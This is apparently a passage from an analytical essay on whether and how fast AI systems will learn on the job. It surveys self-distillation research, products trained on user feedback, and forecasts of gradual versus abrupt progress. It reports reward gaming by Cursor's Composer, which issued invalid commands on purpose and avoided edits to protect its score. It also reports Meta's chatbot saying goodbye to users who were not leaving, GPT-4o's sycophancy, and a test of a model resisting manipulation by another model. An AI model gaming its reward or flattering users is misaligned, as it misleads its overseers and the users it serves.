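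Self-distillation can preserve a wrong lesson as easily as a right one, so feedback still matters. Patel imagines giving the AI a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a week of work and distilling only the weeks that got a thumbs-up. That is one bit of feedback per week, and a week rated good may still contain several wrong conclusions.

### Learning from experiences that happen once

At work, a model usually gets one attempt at each situation. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system for this case in *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"). It stores each conversation as it happens and trains the model in the background, reusing each conversation for many updates before discarding it.

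One test of self-distillation used 100 conversations in which another model tried to talk a Qwen model with 8 billion weights into breaking its instructions. The attacker changed its tactics as the Qwen model improved. By the end, the Qwen model trained through self-distillation held out in 75.2% of cases, up from 27.2% before training. With earlier examples placed in its context instead, it held out in 24.1%. Performance on conversations it had already learned from fell by 4.2 points with self-distillation and 8.9 points with examples in context.

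The final scores include conversations the model had trained on. On conversations it hadn't yet trained on, it averaged 61.2% with self-distillation and 28.3% with examples in context, so most of the improvement carried over to new ones. An editor who comments on five drafts a day would produce 100 comments in four working weeks, so this is one of the most encouraging results for learning at a human pace. But all 100 conversations tested much the same skill, and an automatic checker scored them.

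With a different reinforcement learning method, reusing conversations for up to 25 updates helped. Reusing them for 50 made training unstable because the old conversations no longer resembled what the model would do, although self-distillation still worked with reuse for 50 updates.

### Corrections that spread too far

*Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* describes a way to learn from a single written correction. The model answers again with the correction in its prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give this new answer without the correction in the prompt. With very little data, this method could beat both ordinary fine-tuning and leaving the correction in the prompt. But the researchers had trouble when corrections accumulated, and the model sometimes broke earlier rules again.

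A correction can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. A model that learns to open clips on the surprising remark might start putting the most surprising line first in contracts. *RLVF* (2024) addresses this overgeneralization. One of its prompts asks the model to explain in two or three sentences whether the feedback applies before it answers. That works within a session, but training the correction into the weights requires including cases where it doesn't apply.

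In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) had a model generate its own practice questions. The model's task was to calculate the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules, such as 15% off books for students. Given the rules and three example questions, the model invented thousands more questions and decided which rules applied to each. It then answered each question with only those rules in its prompt, and the researchers trained it to give similar answers without any rules.

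| What an 8-billion-weight Qwen model trained on | Correct prices, without seeing the rules |
|---|---|
| Three questions, with all the rules in view | 3% |
| 8,000 invented questions, with all the rules in view | 30% |
| 8,000 invented questions, with only the relevant rules in view | 36% |

The only human input was the rules and three questions, but storing the rules in the weights still took thousands of practice questions. A Llama model of the same size scored only 4.5% even with the rules in its prompt, and after training it scored 3.4% without them. Self-distillation can preserve a lesson only if the model can already use it in context.

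Many of an editor's corrections aren't stated as rules. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) proposes using the user's next message as the lesson. If the editor replies "too slow", a copy of the model that has read her reply judges the draft again. The system also writes down hypotheses about what the user wants and revises them over time, which might stop it from turning one remark into a general rule.

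*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) mentions a related system that repeatedly extracts general lessons from records of its deployment and distils them into its weights. Like the hypotheses, this adds an interpretation step before anything becomes permanent.

### Practice environments that the model builds itself

Patel describes a more ambitious idea, which he calls "dreaming". After a session, the model would write a simulation of that session's work, practise in it many times and reinforce what succeeded. Its weights would then contain skills from far more practice than the job had provided. Dreaming would use a huge amount of computing, but he suggests that users who now tell a programming tool to summarize its context might one day tell it to dream.

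His argument starts from the slow progress of AI at operating ordinary software. A program can easily check whether an online order went through, but developers can't send a thousand copies of a model through Amazon's checkout because Amazon would block them. Instead, they have to build imitations of shops, email and chat programs, which takes a lot of labour. A model that could write accurate imitations could practise as much as needed.

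A model that practices in a simulation may learn the simulation's errors. If it simulates an editor who loves fast cuts and the real editor doesn't, a thousand practice clips will train it to make cuts the real editor doesn't want.

Models already benefit from simpler kinds of practice that they write themselves, such as the shopping questions, but even plain questions and answers can go wrong. Fang and colleagues trained a second model to invent harder practice questions about a user. This helped after one session, but over many sessions the questions drifted onto unrelated topics and crowded out the facts the first model needed to remember.

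### Whether models have seen enough examples of learning

Models may also learn poorly on the job because their training data contains few examples of it. Books and web pages mostly contain finished work, and seldom show somebody failing, receiving feedback and gradually improving over months. Children, by contrast, grow up acting, making mistakes and getting a response. Existing architectures might therefore be capable of learning this way but lack suitable training data.

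Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested part of this idea in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026). They turned mathematics problems into conversations between a student and a teacher, which could be the same model. The teacher had extra information, such as the solution, and gave hints without revealing the answer. They then trained the student with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving the problem within a limited number of attempts.

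After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash also made better use of feedback in other subjects:

| Task, with hints from a teacher | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained on conversations with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzles | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

On one hard problem, the original model repeated the same wrong answer after two precise corrections, while the retrained model used the hints to find the solution. Practice at learning from feedback can thus help a model learn more from each correction. This weakens the case that models need a fundamentally new learning algorithm, at least for learning within a session, although the gains on two of the three tasks were small.

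Klissarov and colleagues say they haven't worked out how to make these temporary gains last. Their training rewards a student model for doing better later in the same conversation, so it creates no incentive to preserve anything for future conversations. The note-writing exercise in *Prosaic Continual Learning* would create that incentive, because it would reward a model's notes from one session only if they helped in later ones.

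## What products that learn from their users show

Most of the experiments so far took place in a laboratory, on problems that researchers chose and often with simulated users, but a few companies have trained models on what their customers do. Cursor has published the most detailed accounts, and by 2025 it was updating one of its models several times a day.

### Learning from a keystroke

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the edit appears as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In September 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company used those keystrokes to train the model.

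Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model had to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is:

**0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25**

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code.

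This standard form of reinforcement learning works properly only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor receives 400 million requests a day, so 25 to 33 million arrive in that time. An editor who comments on five drafts each working day would need 20,000 years to comment on 25 million. But Cursor doesn't report how many of the requests it trained on, or whether far fewer would have been enough.

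The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70. The model therefore improved mainly by making fewer suggestions that programmers didn't want, which is useful but a narrow lesson to learn from so much data.

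### From autocomplete to coding agents

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and writes whole pieces of code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

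Cursor also trains Composer in simulated programming environments, but programmers are much harder to simulate than computers. Training on real users avoids the errors that come from simulating them. However, the signal from real users is noisy, and Cursor found that it needed large batches of data to see any progress. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

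Composer also found ways to get good scores without doing good work. Cursor had originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to issue an invalid command deliberately to avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was dropping and changed the reward.

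Training on real use hasn't replaced training on artificial tasks. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the company Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for Composer 2.

Other companies also use customers' behaviour to improve their models, though the cycles they describe are slower. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot tool and tests the most promising on a small share of real requests. Its engineers decide what to change in the training between versions. Google's Vertex AI instead lets customers train small sets of extra weights for Gemini, according to Transformer. This can give a company its own version of the model, but the company has to set up the training itself, and the model doesn't learn just from being used by staff.

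### When users reward the wrong thing

Under Tab's simplified reward, the suggestions that Douglas closes even though they are 90% right would earn −0.25, the same as useless ones. Random errors of this kind tend to cancel out across millions of users, but systematic errors remain however much data a company collects.

Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers used 100,000 messages with hearts and 900,000 without to train a model to predict which replies would get one. They then used its predictions as a reward for training a Llama model with 70 billion weights, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

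| Weight given to predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so chatbot messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Models trained on these hearts began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye.

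Hearts are so rare that the smaller improvement was barely detectable even with a million prompts. At these rates, the first version would have received about 1,000 hearts per million replies and the second about 1,097. If the two versions were equally good, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 3% of the time.

OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update completed on April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main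 reward, which had been limiting the flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's checks didn't catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

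In both cases the training worked as intended and produced more of what users rewarded. A more sample-efficient algorithm would have learned to flatter from fewer ratings. These failures therefore support the feedback view, particularly the part about interpreting feedback. A sensible new employee knows that a client who enjoyed a meeting hasn't necessarily received good advice.

### Learning from what users write back

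Users' written replies can explain what was wrong, and they are much more common than hearts. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. Users asked the model to try again and gave it some kind of feedback in 26.5% of their messages, and praised it in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of their messages were retry requests with feedback.

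The researchers had a Llama model with 8 billion weights revise the unsatisfactory answers in the light of the user's reply, then trained it to prefer the revisions. On later conversations, an AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones:

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| On answers rewritten without seeing the user's reply | 46.3% |
| On answers rewritten using the user's reply | 52.0% |

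The model achieved about 70% of the gain by writing new answers to the same requests without the users' feedback. The users' replies added 5.7 points. When the researchers trained the model only on revisions that a separate scoring model rated highly, its results improved by 23.4 points on their tests with users' conversations and by 17.7 on standard tests. Without this filter, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points. Much of the useful information may therefore have come from the scoring model.

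Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results from a similar idea. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained smaller models on the new answers. These are the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B:

| Training | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Long, complex requests (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
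| On answers rewritten without the user's feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| On answers rewritten with the user's feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The feedback helped with short questions but hurt with long ones. One possible reason is that long requests already specify what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid follows them less closely. In another test, a scoring model that was given only the user's original request compared answers rewritten with and without the feedback. It rated the answer that used the feedback higher just 19% of the time. Many of the users' replies had evidently added a new request instead of pointing out a mistake.

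Praise can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise models for complying with inappropriate requests. *WildReward* (2026) describes users complaining when a model correctly refuses.

A single reply from a user can also contain several lessons that apply to different situations. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a fact, points out a length limit, suggests an analogy with a kitchen and asks for an unrelated poem. Any good answer to the original question must get the fact and the length right, but the kitchen analogy is one of many good options and the poem is irrelevant. The paper's system trains one set of extra weights on the necessary corrections and another on the optional ones. The second set determines whether an optional improvement suits the task. An editor's "don't open on the host's question"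 would be hard to classify, because it is optional for editors in general but necessary for her.

Self-distillation can use replies without sorting them first. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied SDPO to 14,000 real conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. If that message was unrelated to the previous answer, it hardly changed the model's probabilities, so it had little effect on training. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models answer ordinary requests, and did slightly better in mathematics, programming and creative writing. When trained on 14,000 conversations picked at random, rather than ones selected for containing feedback, it reached 50.7% on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at mathematics and programming.

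These gains are small for 14,000 conversations. But the conversations came from thousands of people who wanted different things, and training could teach the model only the preferences they shared.

### One firm and a million users

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel argues that every successful product that learns from its users has had to learn the same thing from millions of them. Tab, for example, learns which edits programmers accept, and this objective is the same for every programmer. Patel had seen no product that learned different things for different users, which he blames on sample inefficiency. He writes that one person's session may contain plenty for a human to learn from, but not enough to train a model.

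This example shows how much pooling helps and where it stops helping. Suppose a million people in 100,000 firms of ten employees use the same AI system, and each sends it 20 messages per working day. The rate of heart reactions below is Meta's, and the share of written corrections is close to what Jin and colleagues found. The other figures are invented.

| Per working day | One firm | A million users |
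|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 20 million |
| Hearts, at 1 per 1,000 messages | 1 every five days | 20,000 |
| Written corrections, at 1 per 4 messages | 50 | 5 million |
| Corrections about a firm's own ways, at 1 per 50 corrections | 1 | 100,000, or 1 for each firm |

The million users would need five days to provide the 100,000 hearts that Meta used, while the firm would need 2,000 years. Pooling multiplies the data by 100,000 for lessons that apply to every user, but it adds nothing for lessons about how one firm works, because other firms' corrections reflect their own habits.

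One local correction each working day comes to 250 a year. If the firm has 50 habits to teach, each gets five corrections a year. A good employee could learn a habit from five corrections. The CLaaS system had 100 conversations to learn a single skill from, and at five a year, collecting 100 corrections for each habit would take 20 years.

How much data a learner needs also depends on how strong the preference is. Suppose an editor approves some share of clips cut in one style and a different share of clips cut in another. A standard rule in statistics gives the number of clips needed to find out which style she prefers:

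**clips per style ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²**

Here *p* is the average approval rate and *d* is the difference between the two rates. This many clips gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the editor approves 80% of one style and 30% of the other, 16 clips of each are enough, which takes about seven working days at five drafts a day. If she approves 51% and 49%, the test needs 10,000 of each, which would take 16 years at the same pace.

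This helps explain why Cursor needs such large batches. It was looking for improvements of a few percent in a noisy signal, and no learning algorithm can detect a slight preference from a handful of yes-or-no responses. But an employer cares most about strong preferences, which take far less data to detect. This weakens Patel's inference from Tab, because a product that needs millions of signals to find small improvements shared across users might need far fewer to learn what one person clearly dislikes.

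Experiments with simulated users support this. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on replies from one simulated user who liked short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and over 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted.

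*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated users from several professions. Its system turns each user reply into a score. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the system also turns it into a written hint. The system adapted to each user's preferences in about ten sessions, faster than methods that store notes or reusable procedures.

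An editor would write fifty comments in only two weeks. But the artificial user's taste can be described in one sentence, and the untrained model did about as well with that sentence in its prompt. The model could already write short, casual summaries, so it only had to learn that this user wanted them. Artificial users also reply to every answer and never misremember what they asked for. These results show that today's algorithms can learn a simple, consistent preference from one person's feedback, but not that they can learn a job.

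The lack of products that learn separately for each firm could also have causes other than the algorithm, such as the difficulty of testing. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after its release. A developer with 100,000 business customers would have 100,000 changing models to check. Storage isn't a cause, since Transformer notes that a small set of extra weights takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Douglas told Patel in 2025 that the difficulty of learning on the job was more social than technical. Patel replied that nobody had forbidden it at his podcast, and that the models lacked the ability.

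Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on the same amount of data from only ten. But they tested both models on a wider group of users, so the result shows that training on more varied users helps a model serve people in general. It leaves open how well the second model had learned to serve the ten people whose data it was trained on.

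Cursor said in March 2026 that it was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations, but its published results all come from pooled data. They show that current algorithms can improve a working product when signals are plentiful and reasonably clean, as the feedback view predicts. Because Cursor has never had to rely on as few corrections as one firm provides, its results can't show whether a better algorithm could learn from those alone.

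## Which answer makes the arrival gradual and which makes it abrupt

Employers will rely on a system that learns on the job only if it can learn the job from the corrections they can give it. Each job therefore has a threshold, and on-the-job learning arrives suddenly if many jobs cross their thresholds at the same time. A simple model with invented numbers helps work out when that would happen.

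### A threshold for each job

Suppose an employer will give a new system 100 corrections, which is four working weeks of comments from an editor who sees five drafts a day. With today's methods the median job takes 10,000 corrections, and about two-thirds of jobs take between 1,000 and 100,000. If the logarithm of the number of corrections follows a bell curve, the share of jobs that the system can learn is:

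**share = Φ( log₁₀(corrections supplied × efficiency gain ÷ corrections the median job needs today) ÷ spread )**

The efficiency gain is the number of corrections today's systems need divided by the number the system needs. The spread is the standard deviation of the bell curve, here one order of magnitude. Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from its centre. Without any gain, *z* is −2 and the share is 2%.

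| Efficiency gain | Corrections the median job needs | Share of jobs the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2% |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 16% |
| 100 times | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 84% |

If efficiency triples every year, the share rises from 2% to 6% after one year, 15% after two, 28% after three and 46% after four. It passes 50% about two months later. A single discovery that improves efficiency a thousandfold takes the share from 2% to 84% at once.

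The result also depends on how much jobs differ, and steady progress can look like a sudden breakthrough if they are similar enough. Suppose the spread is only a quarter of an order of magnitude, so that two-thirds of jobs lie within a factor of 1.8 of the median. When the median job needs 200 corrections, the system can learn 11% of jobs. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, the median job needs 50 and the system can learn 89%. If efficiency tripled every year, that change would take 15 months, compared with five years for the wider spread.

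Nobody has measured the spread for real jobs. In the experiments with richer feedback, the number of attempts needed ranged from under a hundred to tens of thousands. This suggests a wide spread, but the experiments also used different methods and standards of success.

Jobs may differ less than single tasks do in how efficient a learner they require. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that people do a hundred things a day that need judgement and context learned on the job. Suppose a job consists of 100 unrelated tasks, each with its own threshold, and a system can take over only when it can learn them all. A system that can learn 97% of tasks can then do only about 5% of jobs (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), while one that can learn 99.9% of tasks can do 90% of jobs. With the wide spread, going from 5% to 90% of jobs takes a 16-fold gain in efficiency, while going from 5% to 90%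 of single tasks takes a gain of more than 800-fold. Whole jobs would become learnable much later than the table suggests, but more suddenly. Employers could make the change more gradual by splitting jobs up and handing over the easy tasks first.

Richer feedback and a better learner have the same effect in this formula, as they did in the accounting of corrections at the start. The two views differ on whether an improvement is likely to reach every job at the same time.

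### Progress one field at a time

If poor feedback is the bottleneck, somebody has to improve it, and today developers mostly do this separately for each kind of work. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel argues that a field must have results that a program can check and must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. In programming, for example, they can give a thousand instances of a model identical copies of a project with a missing feature. Patel has heard that models are especially good at the programming language Go because it has a standard way to manage packages, while Python and TypeScript offer a huge number of combinations of tools and styles.

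Fields differ greatly in how easily developers can replay them:

| Work | When the result is known | Whether developers can replay it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Within minutes | Yes, as often as they like |
| Ordering goods online | Within minutes | Only in an imitation of the shop |
| Cutting a clip to an editor's taste | When the editor looks at it | The cutting, yes, but not the editor's reaction |
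| Winning a court case or an election | After months or years | No |

At the far end are tasks in which other people react to what the system does and the world changes between attempts. Reinforcement learning researchers have long recognized this as an unsolved problem. Patel asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. By this reasoning, progress would begin with programming and mathematics, spread to office software as developers build imitations of it, and reach politics late or not at all.

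The way companies now produce training tasks fits this picture. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a data industry worth about $10 billion that divides the economy into ever narrower specialities, such as from finance to private equity, then leveraged buyouts, then cross-border buyouts. A company hires an expert in the speciality to design realistic documents and spreadsheets, tasks, and success criteria. AI developers buy thousands of these environments.

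Suppose jobs fall into 20 fields of equal size, and good tests and graders improve learning a thousandfold in the field they cover. When a field gets them, the learnable share of its jobs jumps from 2% to 84%, but the economy-wide share rises by only four points. If one field gets them every four months, the process takes almost seven years. Workers would see their own field change abruptly while the economy as a whole changed gradually. AI agents could shorten the process, and invertedpassion suggests that they can help even with interviewing the experts. If they made the work ten times faster, all 20 fields would have tests and graders within eight months.

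But twenty may be far too few. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that the next task will be just as specific. Building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved. If good feedback has to be built separately for each laboratory, progress through better graders could stall while AI still can't do most jobs.

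If weak feedback is the limit, AI learning on the job could arrive suddenly, provided one model can judge work in every field. A model that overcame the poor self-judgement Greenblatt describes could then produce its own feedback in all of them at once. But in the experiments on revising work, criticism helped only when the critic had seen the marking guide, so a general judge would probably still have to learn what each employer wants.

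AI companies are betting that models can learn quickly within a session, which depends on whether practice on replayable tasks carries over to work that can't be replayed. Patel calls this an open empirical question. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has remarked that models may do worse on long contexts if they trained on short ones. Patel sees this as a hint that generalization is weak, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. If the bet succeeds, companies could spend years training models one field at a time and then see them improve abruptly in all the remaining fields.

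### One discovery for every job

The algorithm view makes a jump easier to imagine, because a better learning procedure would help in any job. Byrnes sets out the most extreme version in *Foom & Doom 1*. He notes that 8 billion people share basically one brain design, and that a person can learn industrial design without anyone first redesigning the brain. He thinks the right algorithm would remove the need to adapt AI to each new use, work that many AI researchers expect future AI systems to do.

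He expects this algorithm to come from outside today's language models, and he takes the human cortex as proof that it exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome, yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets. He guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, it would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He puts the calendar time at two years at most, and possibly zero, because a single training run might be enough to reach superintelligence.

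The system Byrnes describes would still have to learn some jobs. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it couldn't answer questions about it at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would know more than the world's experts. This is purely on-the-job learning, and in the threshold model it corresponds to a huge gain that every job shares.

There might also be little warning. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. Byrnes's algorithm would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero. As long as it was worse than language models, few people would use it or pay attention to it. He thinks nearly every obstacle to its becoming superintelligent would also keep it from becoming useful, so by the time people noticed it, it would already have overcome most of them.

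One objection is that somebody should have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he gives a few examples of simple ideas that took surprisingly long to appear, including wheels on suitcases. He gives only a vague estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, "probably 5–25 years". He bases the argument on how he thinks the brain works, and there is no working prototype to test it on.

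A less extreme discovery could also produce a jump. The game experiments suggest that the best models already learn quickly within a session, so they may mainly lack a reliable way to retain what they learn. A general method for that wouldn't require a new theory of intelligence, but it would apply to both an editor's clips and a biologist's slides.

### Why a discovery might spread slowly

Patel leaned towards the algorithm view in December 2025 but still expected gradual progress. He compared learning on the job with in-context learning. The 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 was titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, yet developers were still improving how well models use their context five years later. Patel predicted that some company would release a feature called continual learning in 2026 and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take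 another five to ten years. If closing the gap takes a thousandfold gain in efficiency, that schedule implies a two- to fourfold gain each year, close to the steady case in the model.

Patel also doubted that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested that a company that solved continual learning would win outright. Patel agreed that this would happen if a complete solution appeared suddenly. But he expected a partial solution, which rivals could figure out by using it, then copy and slightly improve. Other supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as having the most chat users, had done little to reduce competition. This argument is more about who benefits than how fast the change comes. If every company copies a discovery within months, though, employers everywhere get it sooner.

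Vladimir Nesov, who commented in the same discussion as Byrnes, thinks the change could come faster than Patel expected. He sees no prototype yet that only needs to be scaled up, so superintelligence may still be far off. But he thinks someone could invent one at any time, and developers could then bring it up to the level of the leading models within a year. His precedent is RLVR, which became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025. The precedent only partly supports his view, because RLVR spread quickly between companies but each company still needed separate environments for the skills it wanted to train.

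Nesov also expects larger models to match people at much of their work without any such discovery. They would still be slow to learn deep skills, so he doesn't expect them to lead quickly to superintelligence. On his account, improvements to existing models would make the arrival gradual, though a new learning method could still make it abrupt.

In reply to arguments for gradual progress, Byrnes says that if each improvement is easy to make, something else has to slow progress down. He can't see what would hold back an impressive new system even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Three researchers suggested possible causes in September 2026, when Patel asked them for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have changed the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

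Millidge's answer was a lasting gap between training environments and the real world and a failure to solve continual learning, although he thought this unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Each model removes some weaknesses, and the remaining ones become the new bottleneck. O'Neill wondered how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

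Schulman's answer fits the case of 100 tasks well. A system that has learned 97 of an assistant's tasks still needs help with the other three, which may require a different kind of improvement. Byrnes would probably reply that this describes language models and not the algorithm he has in mind.

### Paying for sample efficiency with computing

A discovery could work for every job and still be too expensive for most of them. The essay that started the discussion Byrnes joined argues that developers already know roughly how to learn more from less data, and that most of the known methods, including rehearsal, use more computing. Another of its examples is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns to generate one document from another on a similar theme. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given, but it required finding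 pairs of related documents, training the generator and producing the new documents.

The essay acknowledges that some methods save both data and computing, but predicts that developers will use these up and that each further gain in sample efficiency will then take more computing. It concludes that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer graphics processor could supply.

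Byrnes guesses instead that a single gaming processor would be enough, even for training from scratch. He says he bases this mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and to a lesser extent on sample efficiency. If he is right, the hardware for a worldwide change already exists, but if the essay is right, the change can go only as fast as companies build data centres or reduce the cost of learning.

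In his 2025 comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, more than 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as efficiently as the best human learners with no more computing than a brain uses, developers could immediately train one that was vastly superhuman. So he expected either that models would fall short of human sample efficiency for some time, or that matching it would take more computing per experience than a brain uses.

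High computing costs can make a discovery's effects arrive gradually. As a rough example, suppose a new method lets a system learn 84% of jobs, but the computing for the first year costs $1 million per job. Almost no employer would use it for a job that pays $50,000 a year. If the cost falls threefold every year, it will take about two years and nine months to match that salary. The cost would match higher salaries sooner, so the method would spread from the best-paid jobs to the worst-paid. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also cost far more than the human testers' did.

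Sample-inefficient learning slows AI's arrival less where many copies can use the same lesson. According to the essay, once a model has been trained, another copy needs only the computing power to run it. AI could therefore replace many workers even if it remained a hundred times less data-efficient than people. People would keep an advantage in work that is too specific to repay the cost of training, or that changes faster than developers can retrain the model.

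### Copies that share what they learn

When a human assistant learns an editor's craft, nobody else becomes better at it, but a developer can copy what one instance of a model learns to all the others. In his December 2025 essay, Patel credited Millidge with the idea that AI agents might do jobs and then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model that combines it. Patel expected this to be the main source of further improvement once AI reached the human level, and he called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

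Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing currently goes to serving users, and that hardly any of it helps to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship.

In the threshold model, pooling corrections across employers helps with whatever their jobs have in common. Suppose a job takes 10,000 corrections to learn, of which 9,000 apply to the whole occupation and 1,000 are specific to the employer. If each employer supplies 100 corrections, the first 90 employers can teach the general part. Each later employer then needs to supply only the 1,000 specific to it. If all jobs divide this way, the share of jobs that a system can learn rises from 2% to 16% without any improvement in the algorithm. Reaching half of jobs then takes a tenfold gain in sample efficiency instead of a hundredfold one,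 or about two years of annual tripling instead of four.

After the first 90 employers, additional ones mostly teach the same general lessons. Patel similarly expects the first thousand AI consultants to each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less. Knowledge specific to an employer still has to come from that employer.

Pooling can make the change within an occupation very sudden. Once enough copies have learned the general part of a job, the developer can release the skill to every customer on the same day. Pooling could also favour the company with the most users, since rivals can copy a training method more easily than corrections from another company's customers. That weakens Patel's case for quick imitation, although his point that earlier advantages of this kind faded still gives it some support.

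In Patel's picture of the end of 2027, AI arrives more gradually across occupations. He imagines a system that works alongside a user for a week and gets better at tasks close to those it trained on. It then builds on those tasks to learn others close to them. Its range of skills would grow with each round of real work, so the pace would depend on how long that work takes.

### When AI systems do the research

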